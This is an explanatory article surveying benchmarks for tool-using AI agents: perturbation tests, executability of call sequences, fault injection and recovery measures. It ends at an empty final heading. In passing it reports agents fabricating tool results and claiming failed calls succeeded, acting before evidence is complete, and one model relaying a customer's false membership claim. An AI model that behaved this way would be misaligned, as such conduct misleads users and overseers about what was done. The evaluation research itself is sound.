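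In the earlier metro run, for example, the tester renamed `calculate_route` to `svc_rt_07` and the model called `estimate_travel_time` instead. The call exists, its format is valid and the list contains a tool with that name, so the run passes the first three checks. It fails the fourth because the scorer knows that `svc_rt_07` is the intended tool under another name. The observed error, a wrong tool, is also an expected primary error for a changed tool description, so the scorer does not need to walk back. The scorer places the failure at S1 and records neither a cascade nor a boundary violation.

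It is harder to see how the published rules could produce a cascade. In Zheng and colleagues' example, altered names lead a model to pick the wrong tool and fill in arguments for it. The observed error is an incorrect argument, which the scorer traces back to the choice of tool. But in the order given above, a wrong tool fails the fourth check, and the scorer doesn't compare argument values until the sixth, so the observed error should have been the wrong tool. Elsewhere they mention runs with several failing flags, so the scorer probably considers more than the first failed check.

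Tracing a symptom back to the first failed stage also depends on the testers' expectations. The scorer interprets the symptom based on which part of the call the tester disturbed and which errors should follow. This is an advantage in an experiment, where the tester knows what changed. In a log from a deployed system, nobody has recorded the disturbance in advance, so the procedure would need another way to decide which stages are compatible with the symptom.

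### Robustness, drop and the two failure rates

For a run to count as a success, the model must choose the intended tool, supply valid and matching arguments, obtain the expected output where execution applies, and return the expected final result. A model's robustness to one kind of perturbation $f$ is its average success over the three severities, and the drop is the difference from its success in the clean setting:

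$$\text{Robust}_f = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\text{Succ}_{f,\text{light}} + \text{Succ}_{f,\text{medium}} + \text{Succ}_{f,\text{heavy}}\right), \qquad \text{Drop}_f = \text{Clean} - \text{Robust}_f$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, succeeded on all clean tasks. With altered tool results, its success rate was 0.661, 0.625 and 0.417 at the three severities. Its robustness is the average of these three rates, 0.568, and its drop from the clean rate is 0.432.

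Two further measures apply only to failed runs. If $\mathcal{F}_f$ is the set of failures under perturbation $f$, $e_i^o$ is the observed error of run $i$ and $e_i^p$ its primary error, then the cascade rate is

$$CR_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}_f|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}_f} \mathbb{1}[e_i^o \neq e_i^p].$$

The boundary-violation rate is the share of the same failures for which the scorer reports a boundary violation. When the cascade rate is high, a developer who saw only the observed error would often be misled. A high boundary-violation rate would cast doubt on the test itself, because the perturbations would be causing failures where the testers did not intend them.

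### Where seven models failed

Zheng and colleagues built 40 local tools and sampled 16 of them for the main experiment. They tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 48 starting tasks. They ran each model 48 times on every combination of 14 perturbation subtypes and three severities, for 2,016 perturbed runs per model. Each model also had 192 clean runs as baselines, bringing the total across all seven models to 15,456 runs.

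In the clean setting, the models succeeded in 97.9% of runs. Under perturbation, average success was 0.869 at the light level, 0.724 at the medium level and 0.491 at the heavy level. These averages conceal large differences between the entry points, which appear when the published results for single models are averaged by severity:

| Perturbed part | Light | Medium | Heavy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
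| Tool description | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.918 |
| Request | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.773 |
| Running environment | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.688 |
| Tool result | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.455 |

Models performed well under mild changes to the tool description, the request and the environment. But even a mild change to the tool result, such as a few renamed fields, made them fail more than a third of the tasks. All seven models scored lowest on changes to the tool result, and none reached 0.60.

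Part of that result comes from one subtype, the removal of evidence from the tool result, where success fell to 0.142, the lowest of all 14 subtypes. At the heavy level, some of the missing answers may have been impossible to recover. Without this subtype, average success with altered tool results would rise to about 0.56, still the lowest of the four. The next lowest subtypes were changes to the structure of the result, at 0.460, and contradictory attempts and stale fragments from the environment, at 0.469. New names and vaguer descriptions did little harm, with success at 0.930 and 0.927.

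*Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* supports a similar conclusion for longer tasks. It tested five agents on 427 tasks using MCP tools. Giving the agents only the tools they needed brought modest gains, even though it removed most chances to choose the wrong tool. Many runs still failed because the agent did not continue the workflow, filled in tool requests incorrectly or misused the evidence it received.

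Success didn't always fall as severity rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 43% of medium environment disruptions but 56% of heavy ones. Zheng and colleagues explain that an obvious failure can be easier to classify than an ambiguous mix of cached and partial data.

### What the labels add to the success rates

The primary errors differ sharply between the four entry points:

| Perturbed part | Failed runs | Most common primary error | Cascade rate | Boundary-violation rate |
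|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 247 | Wrong tool (89.1%) | 0.352 | 0.109 |
| Request | 917 | Wrong tool (89.9%) | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Tool result | 2,198 | Incorrect argument (91.7%) | 0.003 | 0.069 |
| Running environment | 944 | Runtime failure (97.6%) | 0.638 | 0.006 |

For disturbed requests, the scorer attributes nine failures in ten to the choice of tool. This is the least expected result, because arguments come from the request, so a vague or contradictory one would seem likely to produce mainly wrong arguments. The cascade rate is only 0.108, so in most of these runs the observed error was already a wrong tool. A developer who responded to confusing requests by improving the instructions for filling in arguments would miss most of the failures.

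When the tester changed the tool description, about a third of the failures (87 of 247) were cascades, meaning that the observed error was not the one the scorer identified as the cause. Altering tool results produced almost no cascades. In those runs, the model had already completed its call and went wrong while reading the result, so the observed error and its cause were at the same stage. For these failures, which make up half of all failures in the experiment, tracing adds almost nothing to a record of the observed error.

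The running environment has the highest cascade rate, at 63.8% of its failures. Nearly all of these cascades must lead back to the runtime feedback itself, because the primary error was a runtime failure in 97.6% of the environment's failures. Zheng and colleagues attribute the high rate to feedback that arrives late in a call and can expose earlier errors in tools or arguments, but all other sources account for only 2.4% of the failures. More likely, models misjudged the state of the execution and then returned something that looked like a different error. The high rate still shows that symptoms mislead here, but it is not evidence of hidden mistakes in choosing tools.

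The labels could help improve the tools as well as the models. Because so many runs failed at reading results, Zheng and colleagues recommend that tools report, in a form a program can check, where their data comes from, how recent it is and whether the call succeeded.

### Four judgements after a disrupted execution

When the running environment is disrupted, the benchmark splits the last stage into four judgments. The model has to state whether the call succeeded, partly succeeded or failed; whether a retry makes sense; what type of failure occurred; and which result to keep. For example, if the metro tool returns the distance of 9 km and then times out, the model should report a partial success and a timeout, recommend a retry, and keep the distance.

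Averaged over the seven models, the answers matched the expected ones as follows:

| Judgement | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Whether to retry | 0.949 |
| Type of failure | 0.917 |
| Status of the call | 0.783 |
| Final result to keep | 0.738 |

The models were good at recognizing timeouts and identifying them as a reason to retry. They more often misjudged what they had received. A run counts as a success only if all the applicable judgements are right, so the average success of 0.688 is lower than any of the four figures. That average would also be a poor guide to repair, because a reader could conclude from it that the models need rules about retrying, which they already handle best.

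These numbers depend on how leniently the scorer interprets the model's labels. Models may describe the same failure in different words, so Zheng and colleagues merge equivalent names for failure types before comparing them. The four judgements are also answers to explicit questions, and a model that correctly calls a timeout retryable might still fail to retry in a real task. A test that ends after one call can't reveal this.

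### Locating the source by experiment

A tester can also look for the source of a failure without a list of expected errors, by adding the parts of tool use one at a time. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this in *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026), using school arithmetic problems with distracting text added. They compared four settings. In the first, the model reasoned in plain text without tools. In the second, it had to write in tool-call format but still had no tools. In the third, it could call a calculator that returned only a meaningless placeholder, and in the fourth, it had a working calculator.

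Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 85.4% of the problems in plain text and 52.1% with the working calculator. For every problem it failed with the calculator, Zhang and colleagues looked for the earliest of the four settings in which it had failed:

| Earliest setting in which the problem failed | Share of the 1,198 failures |
|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 20.6% |
| Tool-call format, no tools | 11.4% |
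| Calculator that returns a placeholder | 58.7% |
| Working calculator | 9.3% |

They also labelled each failed run by the symptom visible in the log, such as too few calculations or reliance on irrelevant text. The comparison of settings shows that the model could solve about four fifths of these problems when it had no tools to use, so practice in arithmetic would be the wrong remedy for most of the failures.

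The method needs no assumptions about which errors may follow from which, but a model that relies on calculators can fail because the calculator returns nothing useful, even if the model handles the calls correctly. Some of the 58.7% that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the burden of making calls probably comes from this effect instead. The tester also has to run each problem in every setting, and chance differences between runs can move a problem from one row of the table to another.

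### Single calls and local tools

ToolRobustBench covers only single calls to local tools. Zheng and colleagues expect some findings to carry over to live services, including the gap between clean and disrupted success and the importance of reading tool results well. They do not expect the exact success and cascade rates, or the findings about the running environment, to carry over.

They also reached the models through different providers, whose software may handle tool calls differently. This may have affected even the baselines. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on every unperturbed task in the set used for tool descriptions, but on only 75% of those in the set used for tool results. The model also scored lowest when tool results were altered, so some of its apparent difficulty with them may have little to do with the alterations.

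The restriction to single calls matters more for the method. When a wrong duration from the route tool ends up in a calendar entry, the calendar call still has a valid format, the right tool and an argument copied faithfully from the record. All five stages can look sound in the call where the user sees the error, because the error began in another call.

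## The case for checking that every call in a sequence can run

A tester who wants to find where a chain of calls fails has to follow it from the start and track what each call changed. For example, a request to share a calendar entry fails if the model hasn't created the entry yet.

Supporters of this approach check whether each call could run, given the tools' rules and the state left by earlier calls. They don't need a reference path, meaning a fixed sequence of intended calls. A model can look up a colleague's contact details before or after it creates the calendar entry and get full credit either way, as long as each call can run when the model makes it. Supporters of outcome scores also accept either order, but the two groups disagree about rejected calls, which a correct final result can hide. When calls move money or send messages, the position of the first invalid call can determine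 how much harm the mistake does and whether anyone can still undo it.

A schema covers only part of a tool's rules. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes interface validity (the arguments fit the schema) from execution validity (the call can run in the current environment). For example, a request to read a file may contain a well-formed path to a file that doesn't exist. The schema alone can't reveal that error, because the error depends on the state of the environment.

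### Required and forbidden events in ToolSandbox

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of models on tools that share a state. It has 34 tools, for messages, contacts, reminders and similar functions, and 1,032 scenarios. In one, the user wants to send a message while the phone's cellular service is off. The user doesn't mention this, and the sending tool returns a connection error until the agent switches the service on. In a harder version, the agent must first turn off low battery mode.

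To score a run without prescribing its path, Lu and colleagues define milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. The message task has four milestones:

1. The cellular setting changes to "on".
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after the setting changes.
3. The agent then calls the sending tool with the correct arguments.
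4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the expected text.

A program rates how closely each turn matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then finds the assignment of turns to milestones that has the highest average and keeps the required order. If $\text{score}_{M+}$ is that average and $\text{score}_{M-}$ is the corresponding figure for the minefields, the run's score is

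$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{score}_{M-} = 0],$$

so a single forbidden event reduces it to 0. Minefields mainly serve tasks that the agent can't complete. In one of them, the agent has no way to learn the current time, so any call to the tool that computes time differences must contain an invented value. GPT-4 made the call anyway and scored 0.

Researchers still use this scoring. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), for example, counts a ToolSandbox run as a success if its score exceeds 0.55, so a run can pass without fully matching every milestone.

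Milestones allow different paths, but someone has to write them for every task. They also don't record most rejected calls. In Lu and colleagues' sample run, the agent tries to send the message, gets an error, switches on the service and tries again. An agent that switched on the service first would meet the same four milestones.

### When a call counts as executable

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, replaced the list of events with a general rule. A call is executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its schema, all stated preconditions hold in the current state, and any earlier result it refers to exists and has the right type. An executable prefix is an opening part of a run in which every call was executable when it was made.

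The scorer is an ordinary program that uses no language model and checks the calls in order. When the environment accepts a call, the scorer updates the state and adds the returned values to those that later calls may use. At the first invalid call, it records the position and a cause and stops checking, but it keeps the rest of the run to determine whether the task succeeded.

The scorer assigns one of five causes. A schema failure means the tool is unavailable or the arguments are invalid. A dependency failure means the call refers to a missing or outdated value. A precondition failure means the call comes before a required step, such as an authorization. A state-consistency failure means the environment rejects the change, and an information failure means the model never obtained the facts it needed for the call. If more than one cause fits, the scorer picks the first in this order, so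 the label depends partly on a convention, but it doesn't affect the measures.

### A run of five calls

Suppose a user wants the metro trip in the calendar and asks the agent to share the entry with a colleague, Ana, whose phone number appears in the request. The agent makes five calls:

| Step | Call | Result | Can this call run? | Have all calls so far run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate the route | 9 km, 22 minutes | Yes | Yes |
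| 2 | Create the calendar entry | The entry's identifier | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Share the entry, with Ana's phone number in place of her contact identifier | Error: no such contact | No | No |
| 4 | Search the contacts for the phone number | Ana's contact identifier | Yes | No |
| 5 | Share the entry, with the correct identifier | Confirmation | Yes | No |

The first-error depth (FED) is the position of the first invalid call, here 3. If a run of $T$ calls has no invalid call, its depth is $T + 1$. The normalized area is the share of the run that comes before the first invalid call:

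$$\frac{\text{FED} - 1}{T} = \frac{3 - 1}{5} = \frac{2}{5}$$

The valid calls at steps 4 and 5 do not increase the area, because every prefix that includes them also includes step 3. An agent that searched for Ana's contact before sharing the entry would need only four calls, and its run would have a depth of 5 and an area of 1.

The other measures describe many runs together. The trajectory executability rate (TER) is the share of runs in which every call is executable, so the five-call run lowers it. The survival curve, which Rezaeian and colleagues call the prefix executability curve (PEC), gives the share of runs that are still intact after $k$ calls:

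$$\text{PEC}(k) = \Pr[\text{FED} > k]$$

The five-call run counts at $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ and drops out at $k = 3$. A run that ends after two valid calls also drops out at $k = 3$, so a falling curve doesn't necessarily mean errors. In one experiment, the curve fell from 0.95 after two calls to 0.69 after three, but 94% of the runs had no invalid calls, so most of that fall must come from runs that had already finished.

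Finally, the recovery rate (RR) is the share of runs with an invalid call that still succeed. The five-call run counts as a recovery. RR measures recovery from the model's own invalid calls, whereas other studies measure recovery from faults that a tester injects.

### Two ways to reach the same success rate

Every run either contains an invalid call or doesn't, so the successes fall into two groups. Let $q$ be the TER, $s$ the success rate among fully executable runs, and $r$ the recovery rate. The share of all runs that are fully executable and succeed is $q \cdot s$. The share that succeed after an invalid call is $(1 - q) \cdot r$. Together they make up the final success rate:

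$$\Pr(\text{success}) = q \cdot s + (1 - q) \cdot r$$

In one experiment with the model Llama-4 Maverick, 10 of 200 runs were fully executable, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded. That gives $q = 10/200 = 0.05$, $s = 1$ and $r = 138/190 \approx 0.726$, so

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.726 \approx 0.74.$$

Of the 148 successes, 138 (93.2%) followed an invalid call. Another agent using the same model on the same tasks succeeded in 79% of its runs, with $q$ at about 0.88 and $r$ at 0. An outcome score would place the two agents close together, although only the first ever repaired a mistake and went on to succeed.

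### Four agent designs on 564 tasks

Rezaeian and colleagues took 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from the multi-turn part of BFCL, a large benchmark of tool calling whose designers describe it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. They added all 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-Bench. Three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick) attempted each task once with each of four agent designs, which makes 6,768 runs:

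- ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, without a separate plan.
- Prompt Planning writes a plan first but doesn't have to follow it.
- Plan-Conditioned ReAct receives the plan as an explicit guide for its calls.
- Dual-Loop adds a check. Before the first call, a language model compares the plan with the tools' rules and returns a faulty plan for revision, up to a limit of five versions.

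With GPT-5.4, the results on BFCL were:

| Agent design | Final success | TER | Mean normalized area | Successes after an invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 of 61 |
| Prompt Planning | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0 of 44 |
| Plan-Conditioned ReAct | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 93 of 106 |
| Dual-Loop | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0 of 12 |

Agents had the same success rate with an unchecked plan as with a checked one. But more than half of the runs with an unchecked plan contained an invalid call, compared with 6% of those with a checked plan. The gap in TER was even wider for the other two models. On ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 succeeded more often with the unchecked plan (0.69 against 0.63, with overlapping confidence intervals), but its TER was higher with the checked one (0.94 against 0.48). A developer choosing by success rate would therefore pick a different design from one choosing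 by TER.

In the BFCL table, much of this divergence comes from one design. In the other three, no run succeeded after an invalid call. With Prompt Planning and Dual-Loop, nearly every fully executable run also succeeded, so TER and final success classify those runs in almost the same way. Oddly, on the same tasks, GPT-5.4 repaired 93 of 106 broken runs under one design and none of 61 under another. Perhaps an unchecked plan leads to mistakes that are easy to repair, such as a placeholder where an identifier belongs.

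The plan checker tests for the same kinds of error as the scorer, including missing values and unmet preconditions, so one would expect it to raise TER. The lack of a drop in final success on BFCL is more informative.

### No consistent gain on τ³-Bench

On the customer-service tasks, checking the plan made little difference. GPT-5.4 had a TER of 0.93 both with and without the check, and plain ReAct did slightly better at 0.95. Llama-4 Maverick had a TER of 0.60 with an unchecked plan and 0.51 with a checked one.

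Rezaeian and colleagues then ran a closer comparison in which GPT-5.4 started from the same plan each time and only the checking varied. The most thorough version, with GPT-5.4 as the checker and up to five plans, changed TER by 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.030). It used about 40,700 more tokens and took 177 seconds longer per task.

One suggested explanation for why the check didn't help is that a plan made in advance becomes outdated when the customer's replies change what the agent has to do. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.4 is that only 12 of its 164 runs with an unchecked plan contained an invalid call, so the check had little to improve. That doesn't explain the result for Llama-4 Maverick, which had 65 such runs and didn't benefit from the check either.

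### Rejected calls as cheap exploration

Some rejected calls are hardly worth counting as mistakes. An agent may look up a station under a name the route tool doesn't recognize, read the error and then use the correct name. If the first call changed nothing and used almost no resources, this can be a sensible way to learn how a tool works. Lu and colleagues write that agents can discover some of the dependencies in ToolSandbox only by trial and error. Yet one rejected lookup at the first step gives a run a normalized area of 0, the same as a run that fails immediately and never recovers.

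Human annotators can be more lenient than normalized area. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, asked experts to label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration and outside failures the agent couldn't avoid. The annotators also mark steps that depend on an earlier error as incorrect, but only until the agent corrects the error. They would probably mark four steps of the five-call run as correct, whereas its normalized area is 2/5.

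In the successful BFCL runs that Fan and colleagues collected, 4.3% of the steps were neutral and 3.8% were incorrect, so exploration and error were both uncommon. The prefix study used different models and agent designs, but the comparison suggests that the Llama-4 Maverick agent, which had 93.2% of its successes after an invalid call, is an extreme case.

The defense of exploration works best for read-only calls, but the published examples of repair include calls with side effects. In ToolSandbox's sample run, the rejected call was an attempt to send a message. Rezaeian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to delete a contact using the contact's phone number instead of its stored identifier. The tool finds no match and rejects the call, and the agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the right contact. If the phone number had matched another contact's identifier, the first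 call would have deleted that contact.

The published measures give a rejected lookup and a rejected deletion the same weight. A tester could separate the two by calculating first-error depth twice, once for all calls and once for only those that can change something.

### Calls that run and are still wrong

A run can also fail when every call is valid. On τ³-Bench, 95% of GPT-5.4's ReAct runs were fully executable, but only 43% of all its runs succeeded, so more than half of the fully executable runs failed. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that an executable run isn't necessarily correct or safe.

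A call may produce the right result without the agent having adequate grounds for making it. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. The agent looks up charge C1 and then refunds charge C2. If C2 happens to be the duplicate and the amount is right, the tool accepts the refund and the final state is correct, even though the agent never checked C2.

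The SafeActBench benchmark uses a program to test whether an agent has established the required facts about the right item before it acts. In 131 of the tasks, the agent should gather evidence and then take exactly one action. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were much better at carrying out the action than at waiting until the evidence was complete. Among the runs in which it acted at all, Claude Opus 5 acted too early in 39% or 43%, depending on the client software, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 46% or 50%. When the evidence was complete, Claude Opus 5 always completed the task correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so at least 95% of the time.

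Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from 43 of these tasks, and three other models still acted in roughly half of the runs. Checking that the action could run wouldn't reveal this problem if the tool accepted the call.

### Successes that break procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often successful runs break the required procedure. They call such a run a corrupt success, though "procedurally invalid success" is a more neutral term. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with four runs per task. A successful run keeps its score of 1 only if it also meets six conditions:

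- The agent's actions comply with the company's policy.
- Its statements about the policy are accurate.
- Its claims about what it has done match its calls.
- The data it reports match the tool results.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers the customer's questions.

Each condition contributes a factor of 0 or 1, so one violation turns a success into a failure. The success rates changed as follows:

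| Model | Retail, result only | Retail, with procedure | Airline, result only | Airline, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke procedure. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 ranks above Kimi-K2-Thinking when only results count, but below it when procedure counts too. Counting procedure lowers success rates more steeply when a model has to succeed in repeated runs. GPT-5's chance of succeeding in all four runs of a retail task fell from 0.58 to 0.24 when procedure was counted.

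In one GPT-5 run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claims to be a Gold member. The agent looks up her profile, which lists a regular membership, but then transfers her to a human colleague with a summary that describes her as a Gold member. The database is unchanged, as the task requires, so the run scores 1. A check that every call can run would probably pass it too, because the false statement is in a well-formed argument to an available tool. The colleague might then grant her compensation she isn't entitled to.

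Most of the six conditions require judgment, and Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, including for GPT-5's own runs. They reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94 to 95% of the flags for each model. This supports the judge's flags but doesn't show how many violations it missed. The all-or-nothing rule also gives a small misstatement about baggage the same weight as a forbidden cancellation. A few apparent violations arose because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act.

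A narrower check that doesn't rely on a judge's reading of each run supports the same conclusion. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts how many state-changing calls in successful runs were made without an earlier lookup that the policy required. For a ReAct agent, the required lookup was missing for 25.4% of these state-changing calls in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks.

Supporters of executability checks can respond by turning such rules into preconditions. If the refund tool refuses to refund any charge that the agent hasn't looked up, a premature refund becomes an invalid call and the scorer will catch it. This works for rules that a program can check, but it wouldn't catch the false Gold membership unless the membership level were a separate argument that the program could compare with the profile.

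### Executability under injected faults

Although half of the BFCL tasks in the prefix study come from categories with a missing function or parameter, Rezaeian and colleagues never made a working tool fail or return false data. The invalid calls therefore came from the models themselves. The results show that runs can break even when the tools work correctly, but not how the same agents would handle an outage.

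The measures would also need adjusting for disrupted runs. If the calendar service times out after a correct call, the environment hasn't accepted the call, so the outage would apparently count as the model's first error under the published rule. A tester would have to log each injected fault and exempt the call it affected.

Implicit faults create the opposite problem. When a false duration from the route tool ends up in the calendar entry, every call can still run, so the sequence has no first error and a normalized area of 1.

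## The case for measuring detection and recovery after a fault

When a route tool returns 2 minutes instead of 22, the model hasn't caused the error, but it can still notice the problem, call the tool again and, if the figure still looks wrong, warn the user. Some researchers therefore assume that tools will fail and judge a model by whether it notices the fault, chooses a suitable response, and reports the outcome truthfully.

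An outcome score can hide the difference between an honest failure and a dishonest one. If the task can't be completed as expected, a model that reports an outage and a model that invents a travel time may both score 0. But a user who knows about the outage can look up the travel time elsewhere instead of relying on an invented one, which might make them miss the start of an expo.

*Beyond Success Rate*, a 2026 workshop paper by Lewandowska, is an early statement of this view. It defines robustness as the ability to handle an error without crashing or passing on a false state, and the ability to find another way to finish the task. To test both, Lewandowska put a program between the agent and its tools. The program intercepts each call with a fixed probability and returns an error code, a malformed or implausible result, or a notice that the tool no longer exists.

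Lewandowska measured the agent's success rate under faults, the share of faults from which it recovered, and the share whose type it named correctly. Another measure is the share of tasks in which the agent looped, crashed or produced nonsense after a fault. With faults in 30% of calls, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fell from 84.5% to 68.9%, and it recovered from 59.4% of the faults. It recovered most often from error codes (65.8%), less often from odd results (52.1%), and least often from tools that had vanished or changed (43.5%).

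GPT-4 Turbo is long outdated, and the other two models in the experiment were smaller and even older. The paper also sorts what agents did after a fault into six categories. They claimed that a failed call had succeeded and made up a result in 12.7% of cases, and they explained the problem and stopped in only 7.7%. Lewandowska labels these figures as shares of all injected faults, but they are probably shares of the unrecovered faults. The six categories add up to 100% and include only failures and refusals to go on, not the recoveries reported elsewhere.

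Random faults also make models hard to compare, because a less efficient model makes more calls and so faces a harder test. If each call has a 30% chance of a fault, a model that completes a task in four calls has a 24% chance of encountering none ($0.7^4$), while one that takes seven calls has an 8% chance. Even a sensible retry can run into a new fault.

### Faults at fixed points in ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in ToolMaze, the benchmark that crosses explicit and implicit faults with transient and permanent ones. They decided in advance where each fault would occur. They also varied how much room a task leaves for a detour, with 100 tasks at each of four levels:

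| Level | Shape of the task | Average number of calls | Valid paths per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A single line without substitutes | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | One step that another tool, or a short sequence of tools, can also do | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | One step with two separate sequences of several tools | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Several such steps in one longer task | 11.0 | 6 |

Each model attempts every task once without a fault and once with each of the four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 runs per prompt. A run may last up to 25 steps.

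At a step where the model can substitute one tool for another, the fault goes to whichever tool the model calls first, and the others keep working. If the fault were tied to one particular tool, a model could avoid it by happening to choose a substitute. Assigning it to the first call means that every model that reaches the step encounters the fault and still has a way around it. In C4 tasks, each branching step can have one fault.

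The right response depends on both the fault and the shape of the task:

| Fault | With a substitute (C2 to C4) | Without a substitute (C1) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | Retry | Retry |
| Explicit, permanent | Switch to the substitute | Stop and report the failed step |
| Implicit, transient | Notice the false result, then retry | Notice the false result, then retry |
| Implicit, permanent | Notice the false result, then switch | Notice the false result, then stop and report |

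Every task appears with all four faults, so a model cannot score well overall by always retrying or by always stopping at the first problem. If it always retries, it will get stuck on permanent faults, and if it always stops, it will abandon tasks it could have completed with a single retry.

### Recovery rate and recovery cost

Zhu and colleagues define the recovery rate for fault type $m$ as

$$\text{PRR}_m = \frac{\sum_{\tau} \mathbb{1}_{\text{recov}}(\tau)\cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{pert}}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau} \mathbb{1}_{\text{pert}}(\tau)},$$

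where $\tau$ ranges over the runs with that fault. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{pert}}$ is 1 if the model actually met the fault, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{recov}}$ is 1 if it responded in a valid way. Runs that went wrong before reaching the faulty tool therefore don't count.

A model can recover from a fault in this sense without finishing the task. It might retry the route tool, get the true duration, and then fail to create the calendar entry. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 90.6% of the faults it encountered but completed only 75.5% of its runs.

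The second measure is recovery cost, which penalizes detours:

$$C(\tau) = 1 - \frac{c^*(\tau)}{\max\{c(\tau),\, c^*(\tau)\}} \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{succ}}(\tau)$$

$c$ is the number of calls the model makes after the first faulty response until the run ends, and $c^*$ is the smallest number needed to finish the task from that point. Suppose the route tool times out once. The best continuation takes three calls: retry the route, create the calendar entry, and share it with Ana. A model that succeeds with five calls scores $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. Any failed run scores 1, the worst possible score.

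The published average cost is flawed because it includes runs that never encountered the fault and counts each as 0. On C3 tasks with implicit permanent faults, Qwen3.5-397B completed none of its 100 runs and had an average cost of 0.73, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed six and had a seemingly worse cost of 0.94. Since a failed run that encountered the fault has a cost of 1, Qwen's average implies that 27 of its runs never encountered it. Averaging only over runs that encountered the fault would correct this and raise Qwen's cost to 1.

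### What a warning changes

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two sets of instructions. The standard prompt requires the model to complete every part of the request and take every fact from a tool, and it doesn't mention failure. The failure-aware prompt adds a warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and an instruction to check that fields are present and values make sense. It also includes a note that other combinations of tools may work, and it allows the model to stop and report a step that it cannot complete.

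Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best clean success rate of the nine models with the standard prompt, and the warning changed its results a great deal:

| Condition | Standard prompt | Failure-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.0% | 76.25% |
| Explicit, transient | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Implicit, transient | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Implicit, permanent | 6.0% | 25.25% |

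When the faults were explicit and transient, the warning raised the success rate almost to its level without faults. The model could evidently retry a failed call and continue, but it often didn't under the standard prompt. A score from that prompt therefore measures the model's default behavior and would be a poor estimate of its ability.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Success with implicit transient faults rose nearly fivefold but remained almost 50 points below the clean rate. The model could therefore catch some false results that it had previously accepted. Different instructions might have helped it catch more, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that it was unable to catch the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6.75% to 43.25% in the same condition.

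The failure-aware prompt also combines a warning, a checklist and permission to stop, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The checklist fits the test closely, since missing fields and implausible values are among the corruptions Zhu and colleagues added to the results. Even so, the prompt is less specific than the recovery hints in ToolBench-X, which told the model what was wrong with the particular tools it had.

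A developer would also want to know whether the warning hurts performance when the tools work. It might lead a model to repeat successful calls or abandon tasks it could have finished. Zhu and colleagues write that they used the failure-aware prompt only with faults, although their table lists a clean score beside it. If their description is right, both clean scores come from repeated runs with the standard prompt, and nobody has measured how the warning affects performance without faults. The two scores would then at least indicate how much results vary by chance, and they differ by at most 3.5 points for any of the nine models.

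### Noticing and stopping

False results were the main obstacle for every model. With the failure-aware prompt, the nine models' average recovery rate was 81.4% for explicit transient faults, which come with an error message, and 27.7% for implicit ones, which return false values. Both need only a retry, so the difference of almost 54 points comes from failing to notice the fault, provided that a careful reader could have recognized the false values. For permanent faults, the rates were 38.1% and 17.6%. This gap is smaller largely because models already had trouble with permanent faults that came with an error message.

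Stopping was harder than switching to a substitute. When an explicit fault was permanent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 55% of the C2 tasks, where it could use a substitute, but in only 6% of the C1 tasks, where the right response was to stop. The failure-aware prompt raised these figures to 70% and 21%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised the C1 figure from 9% to 60%. The standard prompt requires the model to complete every part of the request, so models may sometimes have failed to stop because they were following instructions.

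A model can notice a fault and still respond badly. In one of the published runs, a model recognized that a tool kept returning corrupted data and then called the next tool anyway. It would have passed a test that measured only detection.

### Fabricated answers after a tool failure

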